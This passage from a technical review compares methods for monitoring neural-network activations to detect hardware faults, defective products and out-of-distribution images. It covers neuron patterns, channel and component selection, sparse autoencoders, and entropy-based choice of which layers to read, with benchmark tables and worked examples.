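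Fault size matters much less where the checks have a blind spot. Across both models, the checks missed 45 faults in the attention weights (the shares computed from the queries and keys) at each of the three sizes. In the normalisation step at the start of each block, they missed 48 faults with ten corrupted values but none with 1,000 or more. The attention weights and the scores used to compute them accounted for 77 of the 142 faults missed at the largest size. Catching these would require a check elsewhere, since a more sensitive threshold helps little when a fault barely changes the signals being checked. By contrast, the recomputation caught every fault in the queries and keys, even with ten corrupted values.

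The recall figures are not comparable with those for image classifiers, because Xia and colleagues counted every injected fault, including harmless ones, whereas the 2021 study counted only faults that changed a prediction. With ten corrupted values, the complete system missed more than half of the faults in the forward pass, but the final training loss was almost the same as without faults. Much of this protection came from a separate method that rescales the numbers in the backward pass, where training computes how to adjust the weights.

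Training also offers options that a vision system in operation usually lacks. A monitor can compare one processor with five healthy ones at the same moment, while a car may run only one copy of its network. After an alarm, training can repeat the step before updating the weights, so a false alarm wastes only some computing time. In a vision system that processes ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 0.06% per image would interrupt operation about every three minutes.

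## Tests of monitoring part of a layer

A monitor that skips part of a layer reads fewer activations, whereas one that summarizes the layer with channel sums or quantiles only saves storage. Choosing which part to keep is difficult, and researchers have tried choosing by gradient, at random, by variance and with learned features.

### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each activation to a single bit. A neuron (one unit of the layer) is on if its activation is above zero after ReLU, and off otherwise. The on/off values of all monitored neurons form a pattern. After training, the monitor processes the training images again and stores, for each class, the patterns of the correctly classified images. In operation, it compares the pattern of a new image with those stored for the predicted class. It raises an alarm if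 the new pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of neurons.

Suppose the monitor reads four neurons, and the correctly classified stop signs produced only the patterns 1010 and 1011. A new image with the activations 2.1, 0, 0 and 0 has the pattern 1000, which is one flip away from 1010, so the monitor raises an alarm only if it allows no flips. The pattern 0101 is at least three flips from both stored patterns, so it triggers an alarm even if the monitor allows two. Of the 16 possible patterns, the monitor accepts 2 with no flips, 8 with one and 14 with two, so allowing two flips makes it almost useless here.

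Some neurons matter more than others. With no flips allowed, ignoring the fourth neuron doesn't change which patterns are accepted, because both of its values already occur after 101. Ignoring the third neuron raises the number of accepted patterns from two to four.

An alarm always means that the pattern is new, which Cheng and colleagues consider an advantage for certification, but the prediction may still be correct. The pattern also records only whether each neuron is on, and activations of 0.4 and 10^38 both count as on, so a bit flip that only increases an active neuron's activation leaves the pattern unchanged.

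### A quarter of the neurons for one class

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one neuron after another and merges branches that continue in the same way. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per monitored neuron. However, the diagram can grow too large if it covers many neurons, so the practical limit is around 200 neurons. That is about a tenth of the 2,048 activations in ResNet-50's penultimate layer (the last before the class scores) and 0.02% of the example layer.

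To stay below the limit, they rank neurons by gradient, which measures how much a class's score changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. In the penultimate layer, the gradient is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class, so the ranking needs no examples of anomalies and almost no computation. For a traffic-sign classifier, they built a monitor for stop signs only and kept 21 of the layer's 84 neurons (25%). For a handwritten-digit classifier, they monitored a layer of 40 neurons.

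The paper gives its results as percentages. They fit these counts if the tests used 10,000 digits and 240 stop signs:

| Flips allowed | Digits: alarms | Digits: alarms on misclassified images | Stop signs: alarms | Stop signs: alarms on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | not reported | not reported | 11 | 6 |

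The digit classifier made 119 errors. With no flips allowed, the monitor caught 69% of them and raised 684 false alarms. With two flips allowed, it caught 16% and raised 41 false alarms. For stop signs, allowing three flips removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight detected errors. This is a good trade, but the 11 remaining alarms are too few to show how well the result would generalize.

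It is also unclear whether selecting neurons by gradient picked out the right ones, because Cheng and colleagues did not compare them with a random 21 or with all 84. A neuron with a small weight for the stop-sign class can still react strongly to a strange image, but ranking by gradient would leave it out. The number of flips must also suit the number of neurons, since three flips are 14% of 21 neurons but only 4% of 84.

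The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later version that avoids the 200-neuron limit by storing the patterns as plain arrays and comparing them in parallel on a graphics processor. A pattern of 2,048 neurons takes 256 bytes, so a million patterns would take 256 megabytes. Another extension uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of activation. The number of flipped bits is then harder to interpret, and a diagram with 200 variables covers only 100 neurons.

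### Random channels

Many other tests of selection come from industrial inspection. A common benchmark, MVTec AD, contains photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, such as bottles, screws and leather. The training images show only flawless examples, while many test images show scratches, dents or missing parts. The monitor uses the activations of a network trained to classify everyday photographs, but not the network's predictions.

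*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) reads three layers of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For each position in the image, it joins the activations from all channels into a list of 448 numbers. It records the means and covariances of these lists on normal images, then scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance at each position.

They then shortened the lists in two ways. One was to keep a random selection of channels. The other was principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the channels with weighted sums called components and keeps the components that vary most across normal images. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate defective pixels from normal ones:

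| Numbers kept per position | Random channels | PCA components |
|---|---|---|
| 448 (all) | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 200 | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 93.5% |

A random selection of 100 channels lost only 0.4 percentage points, and the result hardly changed across ten such selections. The 100 channels also did better than a monitor that used all 256 channels of the third layer alone (95.7%).

Cutting the channels from 448 to 100 shrinks each covariance matrix from 200,704 entries to 10,000, so memory use falls proportionally more than the number of channels. The monitor also reads fewer activations. The three layers output 351,232 activations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and a random 100 channels contain about 78,400 of them on average. With PCA, the monitor would still have to read all of them, because every component draws on all 448 channels.

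### Components that vary little

PCA did worse than random selection probably because it removes the components that vary least, which are often the ones that reveal a defect. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested this directly on the same photographs. They averaged each feature map of EfficientNet-B4, another image classifier, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance for the whole image. These are their results for a late layer with 272 channels:

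| Components kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 96.7% |
| Those that vary most, with 99% of the variance | 93.4% |
| Those that vary most, with 95% of the variance | 87.1% |
| Those that vary least, with 1% of the variance | 96.1% |
| Those that vary least, with 0.1% of the variance | 94.5% |
| Those that vary least, with 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% |

The components with 1% of the variance did better than those with the other 99%.

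A made-up example with two channels, A and B, shows why. Suppose both rise in bright images and fall in dark ones. Across normal images, their sum has a standard deviation of 10, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1 because they change together. If a scratch raises A by 1 and leaves B alone, both the sum and the difference rise by 1. That is ten standard deviations for the difference but only a tenth of one for the sum, which is too small to notice.

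A component that varies little describes a relationship that holds in nearly all normal images, and a defect stands out by breaking it. The Mahalanobis distance divides each component's shift by its standard deviation, which gives more weight to shifts in these components. Ignoring the correlations and dividing each channel's shift by its own standard deviation gave an AUROC of only 85.1% for the same layer. Manohar and colleagues have the opposite aim in sensor placement. They want to reconstruct normal states accurately, so they keep the patterns with the most variance.

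The last row of the table uses 15.6 components on average, about one-seventeenth of the total. But the probability that a defective image scores lower than a normal one rises from 3.3% to 10.4%. Summing the distances from nine layers makes the loss much smaller, with an AUROC of 94.0% compared with 94.8% for all components. Each component is still a weighted sum of all channels, so the monitor reads as many activations as before.

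Components that vary little also make it harder to set the threshold, a problem that AUROC does not reveal. For a smaller network, Rippel and colleagues used the training images to calculate a threshold for 0.3% false positives, assuming a Gaussian distribution. The actual rate was 13.5% with all components and 18.9% with only the low-variance ones. With only a few hundred training images per product, it is easy to underestimate the variance of such a component, which makes normal images look abnormal.

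Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, chose components by detection performance instead of variance to see how few were needed. They started with the single component that best separated normal from defective test images, then repeatedly added the one that helped most. For several products, including bottles and leather, fewer than ten components gave an AUROC of 100% or close to it. The best components were not consistently high or low in variance. Some components added late in the search reduced performance faster than random noise did.

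This experiment chose and scored the components on the same defects, so it shows how well a monitor can do when the defects are known in advance. When Gula and Bertoldo chose the components on one type of defect and tested them on the others, performance was usually much worse. A small set can therefore be enough for known defects, but it is hard to choose one for defects nobody has seen. Low variance is still a reasonable guide for choosing a large group of components, but a poor one for ranking individual components.

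### Defective products and faulty networks

A scratched bottle is an anomaly in the pictured object. The camera and hardware work, and the network computes the right activations for the image it receives. The inspection results are therefore evidence about detecting strange images. The setting is also unusually favourable, because the objects are centred and aligned and normal images vary little.

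The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues leaves hardware faults to conventional safety engineering, and none of the selection tests described here injected any. If a fault corrupted a single channel, a monitor that reads a random 100 of 448 channels would have a 78% chance of missing it. A monitor that uses components has to read every channel, but it is less likely to miss such a fault. Each component draws on many channels, so an activation of 10^38 in any one channel would make most components extreme.

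### Reductions after reading

Some methods discard most of a layer's activations, but only after reading all of them. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) describe one, ASH, in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Of the 2,048 activations in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, ASH sets the smallest 65–90% to zero and enlarges the rest or gives them all the same value. The network then computes its class scores from the remaining activations, and the detector takes the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials. The result, called an energy score, is usually higher for familiar images.

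Setting 90% of the activations to zero leaves about 205. Across four sets of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC rose from 86.2% without ASH to 95.1% with it. When the detector accepted 95% of normal images, the share of unfamiliar images it missed fell from 58.4% to 22.8%.

A monitor using this method has to read all 2,048 activations, even though only 205 remain after the cut-off, because the cut-off is a percentile of each image's own activations. Different activations remain for each image. The method also multiplies the remaining activations by e^r, where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of those that remain, so this factor depends on the removed activations too.

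Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* that the benefit comes from this factor and that removing activations does harm. Suppose a familiar image has the activations 4, 3, 3 and 2, and an unfamiliar one has 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their sums are 12 and 8. If only the two largest activations are kept, both sums are 7, so they no longer distinguish the images. But r is 12/7 for the familiar image and 8/7 for the unfamiliar one, so the factors are about 5.6 and 3.1. Multiplying all the activations by these factors gives sums of about 67 and 25, a much wider gap than before.

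Xu and colleagues' own method, SCALE, therefore keeps every activation, and it did better than ASH in all their comparisons. The two papers disagree about the effect of removing activations without enlarging the rest. Djurisic and colleagues found that setting 60% of the activations to zero in this way raised the AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. Xu and colleagues found that detection got steadily worse as they removed more. The two groups used partly different sets of unfamiliar images, which may explain the disagreement.

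PatchCore, an inspection method from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), stores lists of activations from small patches of normal images and scores a new image by how far its patches are from the nearest stored ones. To save time, it reduces the number of stored lists rather than the length of each list. It keeps only a subset, such as 1%, chosen so that every original patch still has a similar one in the subset.

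*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives typical sizes of about 200,000 stored patches for one product and 784 patches for a new image. Comparing every new patch with every stored one takes about 157 million comparisons. Keeping only 1% of the stored patches reduces this to 1.6 million, but the monitor still extracts all 784 patches from every new image. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) notes that the standard method collects all the patches before selecting the smaller set, so building that set takes as many readings as before.

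### The top 100 neurons in a vision-language model

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation*, tested a small selection in CLIP, a model that has learned to match images with text. They measured how much each neuron in one layer varied over 64 normal images and kept the 100 that varied most. To score a patch, the method compares these 100 activations with those of the normal patches and takes the distance to the nearest one. These are the results on MVTec AD:

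| Neurons | AUROC for images | AUROC for pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest variance | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 100 random ones | 81.6% | 78.5% |

Using 100 neurons worked better than using 50, or using 150 or more. Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge of anomalies is concentrated in a few neurons. The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters for this detector. The best number is less certain, because they compared sizes on the same benchmark they used to report results. The score for whole images also includes a comparison with text descriptions that uses a deeper layer, so the monitor reads more than 100 neurons.

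Choosing the neurons with the highest variance does not necessarily contradict Rippel and colleagues, because low variance means something different for a neuron than for a component. A neuron that hardly varies may be inactive on images of this product, whereas a component can hardly vary even when it combines very active neurons, if their activity normally cancels out. The detectors also differ in how they treat variance. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations in components that vary little. Li and colleagues use a distance that does not adjust for variance, so neurons that vary little hardly affect it.

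The detector may also explain why random selection worked so much better in *PaDiM*, where it reached a pixel AUROC of 96.7% on the same benchmark. *PaDiM* accounts for correlations between channels, so it can check some of these relationships in almost any selection. The comparison is not exact, because *PaDiM* also used a different network and kept a larger share of the channels.

### Sparse autoencoders

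A monitor can learn new features from a layer's neurons instead of choosing among them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the layer's activations into a list of features, sets all but the k largest to zero, and learns to rebuild the activations from those k. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as spiders on a web.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on four layers of each of two image classifiers. For ResNet-50, each autoencoder has 1,024 features, of which 64 or 96 are active for any image, so at most 320 are active across the four layers. The detector compares an image's features with their average for the predicted class, then averages the similarity over the four layers.

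On eight sets of unfamiliar images, the method's average AUROC was 89.6% for ResNet-50, compared with 89.3% for the best older method, and 92.4% for a vision transformer, compared with 89.4%. On the hardest set, where the new objects closely resemble familiar ones, reading ResNet-50's inner layers with this method gave only 64.3%, while simply taking the largest raw class score gave 72.5%.

The autoencoder still reads every activation it receives, even though only 64 features are active. It has to compute all 1,024 features to find the largest 64, and each feature can depend on any of those activations. In tests on the transformer, performance improved as the number of active features (k) increased, and levelled off only when k reached about 448.

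The main benefit is that an alarm is easier to interpret. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model label each feature, then checked the labels on 200 normal images and 200 from each of two kinds of abnormal data. The labels of the most active features fitted the normal images more often than the abnormal ones. The drawback is the computation needed to train a separate autoencoder for each layer.

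### Other neurons may work as well

If a monitor works well with a selected set of neurons, this may suggest that these particular neurons are the ones that detect anomalies. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a similar claim about language models, where earlier work had linked false answers to a few neurons. They trained a detector to use as few neurons as possible. Of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, it used between four and ten, depending on the set of questions. Its AUROC was 97.4% on biomedical questions with eight neurons, but only 62.8% on general web questions with four.

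The selection was much less reliable than the best of these results suggests:

- Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 (or below −0.7) with another neuron in the model.
- When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the overlap between two selections was 0.45–0.69 on average. This is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either selection. Two sets of ten with six neurons in common have an overlap of 0.43.
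- A detector that spreads its weight over many neurons ranked them very differently. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were among its top ones.
- No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions.

The detectors still worked on types of questions they were not trained on. The one trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 86.8% on the biomedical questions, although only four neurons were selected for both types. Several small groups of neurons can therefore contain much the same information.

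This evidence comes from language models, but vision networks have similar redundancy. Geissler and colleagues found several pairs of markers that worked about equally well, and Chee and colleagues could rebuild many channels from others. Li and colleagues report that the neurons they selected for five kinds of product look alike in a two-dimensional plot, but a count of the neurons in common would be stronger evidence. Repeating the selection on resampled images would test its stability with little computation.

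An unstable selection is not necessarily a problem for a monitor, because if many sets of signals work, designers can pick the one that is easiest to read. They still have to test that set on anomalies not used to select it, and they probably have to repeat the selection after retraining the network.

Correlated neurons are not always interchangeable, however. In the study by Cavus and colleagues, the highest correlation was 0.973. If two neurons with that correlation have the same variance, a shift in only one of them stands out about four times as clearly in their difference as in the neuron itself. Dropping one of them as a near-duplicate saves a reading, but the monitor can no longer detect when the two diverge.

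## Out-of-distribution benchmarks of layer choice

A designer who wants to read only part of a layer must still choose which layer. Most evidence on this choice comes from benchmarks with out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Some rely on a single late layer, while others get better results by combining several layers from different depths.

### How the benchmarks work

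A benchmark compares one set of normal images with several sets of OOD images. The normal images are often the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K, which show 1,000 kinds of object. The usual OOD sets are 10,000 photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), 10,000 scenes from each of two collections (SUN and Places) and 5,640 pictures of textures. All four exclude subjects that overlap with ImageNet classes.

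Researchers take a trained network, compute a score for each image from one or more layers, and measure how well the score separates normal images from OOD ones. In the ImageNet results below, FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the monitor misses.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) distinguishes semantic shifts, which are new kinds of object, from covariate shifts, which are changes in appearance such as image corruption. Semantic shifts can be near or far out-of-distribution (OOD). For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, other everyday objects are near OOD and handwritten digits are far OOD. None of these benchmarks includes hardware faults.

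### The case for one late layer

Late layers usually have fewer activations, which makes them easier to monitor. For this reason, Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto monitor a single hidden layer near the output in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2023). They argue that an image contains too many numbers to monitor directly, while the output often contains too little information. Their monitor measures how close a new image's activations in that layer are to the centre of the activations for training images from the predicted class.

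Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, compared the four main convolutional stages of ResNet-50. At the end of each stage, they averaged every feature map and added up the averages to get one number per image. In the first three stages, this number had much the same distribution for ImageNet photographs as for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Only the last stage separated them clearly. This held for all four OOD sets and for the other networks they tested.

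Their explanation is that early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which all photographs contain. The last stage responds to patterns typical of the trained classes, and an unfamiliar object has fewer of them.

The Catalyst method therefore uses only the last stage. It caps each channel's average (or its maximum or standard deviation), adds up the results and multiplies an existing OOD score by the sum. With channel averages, this lowered the FPR95 of the energy score on ResNet-50 from 57.5% to 28.4%. Combining it with ReAct, an older method that caps extreme activations, lowered FPR95 from 30.8% to 17.0%.

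A monitor that reads only the last stage's output needs 100,352 activations, about 0.9% of the network's convolutional total. Reading the outputs of all four stages takes 1.5 million, 15 times as many.

However, the comparison of stages used only a plain sum, which misses changes that cancel out. FACER and the detector of Rippel and colleagues can detect such changes from combinations of channels, so the early stages of ResNet-50 may be more useful than this experiment suggests. Catalyst also helped little with near-OOD images. It was only marginally better than SCALE when the normal images came from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from the similar CIFAR-100.

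The best late layer is not always the last one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) looked for unknown objects in street scenes, such as animals or debris on the road. They used DINOv2, a 24-layer vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. It divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and outputs 1,024 numbers per patch in each layer. They trained a small classifier to recognise unfamiliar patches, using street scenes with objects pasted in.

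Hölle and colleagues trained the classifier separately on layers 1, 6, 12, 16, 21 and 24. Layers 16 and 21 gave better results than the early layers and the final one. They suggest that the early layers are not abstract enough, while layers 16 and 21 combine spatial detail with information about what the patch shows. With layer 21 alone and a threshold that catches 95% of the pixels of unknown objects, the monitor flagged only 2.5% of the other pixels on average across five benchmarks. They didn't test combinations of layers, so adding a second layer might have improved this result.

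### Combining layers

Detectors have combined signals from several layers since at least 2018, when Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed one based on Mahalanobis distance. In each layer, it models the activations of each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, and measures the distance from the new image's activations to the nearest class mean. It then takes a weighted sum of the distances across layers.

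Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, point out that choosing these weights requires examples of OOD images, so the detector may work better on those examples than on other anomalies. The detector also performs poorly on benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Guglielmo and Masana quote an AUROC of 60.4% for near OOD and 73.9% for far OOD. An energy score computed from the class scores alone reached 87.6% and 91.2%.

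In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of layer combinations. They tested seven kinds of vision model, including CLIP, DINOv2 and ordinary image classifiers. When they used only one layer, the last was usually best, which agrees with Hassan and colleagues. They then averaged the scores of several layers, always including the last, and tried every combination of each size.

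Combining three to six well-chosen layers improved detection the most. The benefit was clearest for the smaller CLIP models. Detection hardly changed for ordinary classifiers, and combining many layers made it worse for two of the models, including the larger CLIP ViT-L/14.

A simple calculation shows why adding layers can help or hurt. Suppose each layer's score has a standard deviation of 1 among both normal and OOD images, and one useful layer has a gap of 2 between the two averages. That layer alone has an AUROC of 92%. Averaging it with an equally good layer whose errors are independent raises this to 98%. Averaging it with three layers that carry no information lowers it to 76%, because the gap shrinks by a factor of four while the standard deviation only halves. Averaging it with a layer that always gives the same score leaves the AUROC at 92%.

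This fits the finding by Meza De la Jara and colleagues that layers differ more from each other in CLIP models than in ordinary classifiers, where neighbouring layers are more redundant. They also state in an appendix that averaging can make the gap between the mean scores of normal and OOD images larger than the best single layer does. That can't be right, because the average of several gaps is never larger than the largest one. The benefit has to come from the averaged scores varying less.

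Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) found in *Prototype Fusion* that combining layers can also help in convolutional networks. They compared an image's activations in several successive blocks with the average activations for each class, and reported that AUROC improved by up to 4.41%.

### Choosing layers by entropy

Trying every combination on OOD images shows which one would have been best, but a designer usually has only normal images. Meza De la Jara and colleagues therefore propose a selection rule that needs no anomalies or labels.

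The rule starts from a score for each layer. CLIP converts both images and text into lists of numbers that it can compare. For an ImageNet monitor, the text is a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of each class. The monitor compares the image with all 1,000 phrases, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the highest probability as the score. To score an earlier layer, it sends that layer's activations through the same final conversion step. The selection then works as follows:

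1. Run a set of normal images through the network and record the score of every layer for every image.
2. List the candidate combinations, each with at most five layers including the last. A 12-layer network has 562 of them.
3. For each combination, average the scores of its layers, which gives one number per image.
4. Sort these numbers into the bins of a histogram and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of images in each bin.
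5. Keep the combination with the lowest entropy and use it for all new images.

Suppose there are ten images and three bins. A combination that puts 8, 1 and 1 images in the bins has an entropy of 0.64, and one that puts 4, 3 and 3 in them has an entropy of 1.09. The rule picks the first because its entropy is lower.

The reasoning is that an unusual image is more likely to stand out when normal images have similar scores. Low entropy doesn't guarantee this, because a layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but detect nothing. The rule therefore relies on the observation that low-entropy combinations also tended to have a low FPR95 on these benchmarks.

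The table gives the average FPR95 over the four usual OOD sets, with ImageNet as the normal data:

| CLIP version | Last layer only | Layers chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50x4 (convolutional) | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger transformer) | 37.2% | 37.1% |

The averages combine very different results across OOD sets. For ViT-B/16, the selected layers lowered FPR95 from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but raised it from 37.4% to 45.6% on the SUN scenes. On two sets of near OOD images, the selected layers lowered the average FPR95 from 85.1% to 74.8%, so the monitor still missed about three quarters of these images.

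A monitor can read more layers without reading many more numbers. At each layer, ViT-B/16 summarizes the whole image in 768 numbers. Reading this summary at five layers means reading 3,840 numbers, whereas the full output of one layer has about 151,000. Convolutional networks have no such summary in their inner layers, so a monitor has to compute one from the feature maps.

The best combination depended on the normal data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that only four of the 50 best combinations for ImageNet were also among the 50 best for Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs. They conclude that no fixed set of layers works well everywhere. However, the four shared combinations did only slightly worse than layers chosen separately for each dataset by the entropy rule, with an average FPR95 of 30.0% compared with 28.8%. Finding those four required OOD results for both datasets,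 which a designer wouldn't have. Random selection performed similarly on average, but its results varied much more.

### Entropy on medical images

Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested the entropy rule on medical images. They found that the choice of histogram bins could change AUROC by up to 19.3%. Their brain-scan test had fewer than 1,000 normal images, and with so few, a small change in the bins can change which combination has the lowest entropy. They therefore averaged the entropy over five histograms, with 4 to 64 bins. These are the AUROC results for two medical versions of CLIP:

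| Model and normal images | OOD type | Last layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, brain scans | near | 55.2% | 100% | 100% |
| UniMedCLIP, brain scans | far | 8.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue samples | near | 50.5% | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue samples | far | 84.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, brain scans | near | 90.4% | 50.0% | 97.3% |
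| BioMedCLIP, brain scans | far | 49.0% | 60.7% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue samples | near | 52.7% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue samples | far | 46.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

With one histogram, the rule improved on the last layer in all four far tests but did worse in three of the four near tests. Using five histograms fixed two of these three. In the remaining case, the monitor still rated OOD tissue as more normal than normal tissue, and the designer could not have foreseen this from the normal images.

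The best single layer also depended on the type of image. For UniMedCLIP, early layers worked best on tissue samples, where the differences are mostly in texture, and middle layers worked best on brain scans, where anatomy matters more. In most of the tests on everyday photographs, by contrast, the last layer was best.

### The best hidden layer in hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana asked how much a monitor could gain if its designer always knew which hidden layer to read. They calculated an energy score from each layer's activations, in the same way as from the class scores, then used the OOD labels to pick the best layer. Some layers gave OOD images the scores expected of normal ones, so the researchers also used the labels to decide whether a high or a low score should count as abnormal. A real monitor would not have these labels, so the results are closer to an upper limit for this type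 of score.

With the oracle, the best hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 90.3% for near OOD and 96.0% for far OOD, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the class scores. Across three types of network and four sets of normal images, however, the best hidden layer beat the class scores in only 16 of 24 comparisons. Six of the eight losses were on near OOD images. A monitor that uses only the output therefore sometimes outperforms one that uses any single hidden layer, even if the designer chooses that layer with full knowledge of the anomalies.

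The best hidden layer did better than the class scores on all 19 types of image corruption. Its AUROC was 99.7% for Gaussian noise and 96.7% for fog, compared with 84.4% and 71.3% for the class scores. Early layers are good candidates for detecting corruption, probably because they respond directly to changes in fine detail and contrast. New kinds of object were easier to detect in later layers on average, and no single layer was best for every shift.

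Guglielmo and Masana took one energy score from each layer and tried three ways of combining them. The best method compared the list of scores with its nearest neighbours among the training images. Its AUROC was 85.1% for near OOD and 89.0% for far OOD, lower than for the class scores alone. Combining the scores with a Mahalanobis distance worked very well for handwritten digits (99.1%) but poorly for CIFAR-100 (66.0%).

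Corruption can also make new objects harder to detect, to a degree that depends on the layer. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes a test that applied the same 15 types of corruption to normal and OOD images. Noise degraded the scores of deeper layers more, while motion blur and brightness changes degraded those of earlier layers more. A combined score was better on average than any single layer's and varied less between corruptions (standard deviation 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the strongest single layer).

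The choice of detector matters too. Hashimoto, Nishimura and Kurokawa (2026), in *Analyzing Multi-Layer Visual Representations of Large Vision-Language Models for Anomaly Detection*, read several layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. On the product photographs of MVTec AD, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 94.0% with one middle layer of the image encoder, 87.6% with all the tested visual layers together, and 82.3% with the deepest encoder layer tested.

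Hashimoto and colleagues repeated the test on photographs with logical faults, such as the wrong number of parts. A detector that reconstructs the activations did best with all the visual layers (79.9%), although the best single layer was close behind (78.7%). With PatchCore, a single layer again did better (71.4% compared with 67.4%). They suggest that combining layers can make the representation of normal data more complicated than it is in a single layer. They attribute PatchCore's lower scores on logical faults to its local comparisons, which don't easily capture the number and layout of parts.

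### Five taps or seven

The benchmarks so far test whether an image is unusual. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, instead tested whether a monitor can detect misclassified images within the normal data. The network was a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the monitor read it at five points, or taps, after each of the four stages and just before the final classification.

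At each tap, the monitor treats the activations as a signal and reduces them to 112 numbers. Of these, 64 describe the signal's frequencies, 32 are wavelet measures of its patterns at several scales, and 16 are statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network reads the resulting 560 numbers in order of depth and estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong.

The monitor had an AUROC of 90.9% with five taps and 88.0% with seven. This is weak evidence that five taps are enough and that two more do harm, because both figures come from a single random seed, which determines the monitor's starting weights and other random choices in training. With three different seeds, the five-tap monitor scored 90.9%, 50.0% (no better than guessing) and 96.2%.

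The difference between five and seven taps is 2.9 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds is 25.3 points. If both versions vary this much, each would need about 600 training runs for a 2.9-point difference to equal two standard errors. A single pair of runs therefore can't show how many taps to use, or that seven are worse than five.

Other results in the paper are also hard to interpret. Removing the frequency features raised the score from 90.9% to 95.8%, even though the method assumes that errors show up in the frequencies. Arunan J warns that the versions trained for different lengths of time, which may explain the difference. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of only 50.5%, which is surprisingly low because classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong. The same monitor scored 51.9% on the smaller ResNet-18. A useful follow-up would train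 monitors with each number of taps using many seeds, after making training stable enough that no run fails completely.

### Choosing layers for unknown anomalies

One layer is often enough when the designer knows what kind of anomaly to expect. The last stage of a convolutional classifier is a good choice for detecting objects very different from the training classes. An early layer suits noise and similar corruptions, and a middle layer can suit scratches and dents. The designer can test each layer on examples and keep the best, as when selecting channels within a layer.

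A layer chosen for one anomaly can be a poor choice for another. Hassan and colleagues set the cap in Catalyst using noisy versions of normal images as stand-in anomalies. Choosing a layer with the same images would be risky, because it would probably result in an early layer, which may be of little use for detecting new objects.

The *MM++* method of Hossain and colleagues chooses layers using only normal data. It always includes the penultimate layer. To choose the others, it calculates the entropy of each layer's variation within a class, which is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions. It then divides this entropy by the number of activations in the layer's list and picks the layers where the result drops most from the previous layer. Hossain and colleagues regard such a drop as a sign that the network is discarding irrelevant detail.

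This measure has a weakness in networks whose layers differ in width. The entropy of a perfectly even spread over D directions is log D, so dividing by D gives 0.022 for a layer with 256 channels and 0.012 for one with 512. The measure would show a large drop even though neither layer had compressed anything. In most vision transformers, all layers have the same width, so the problem doesn't arise.

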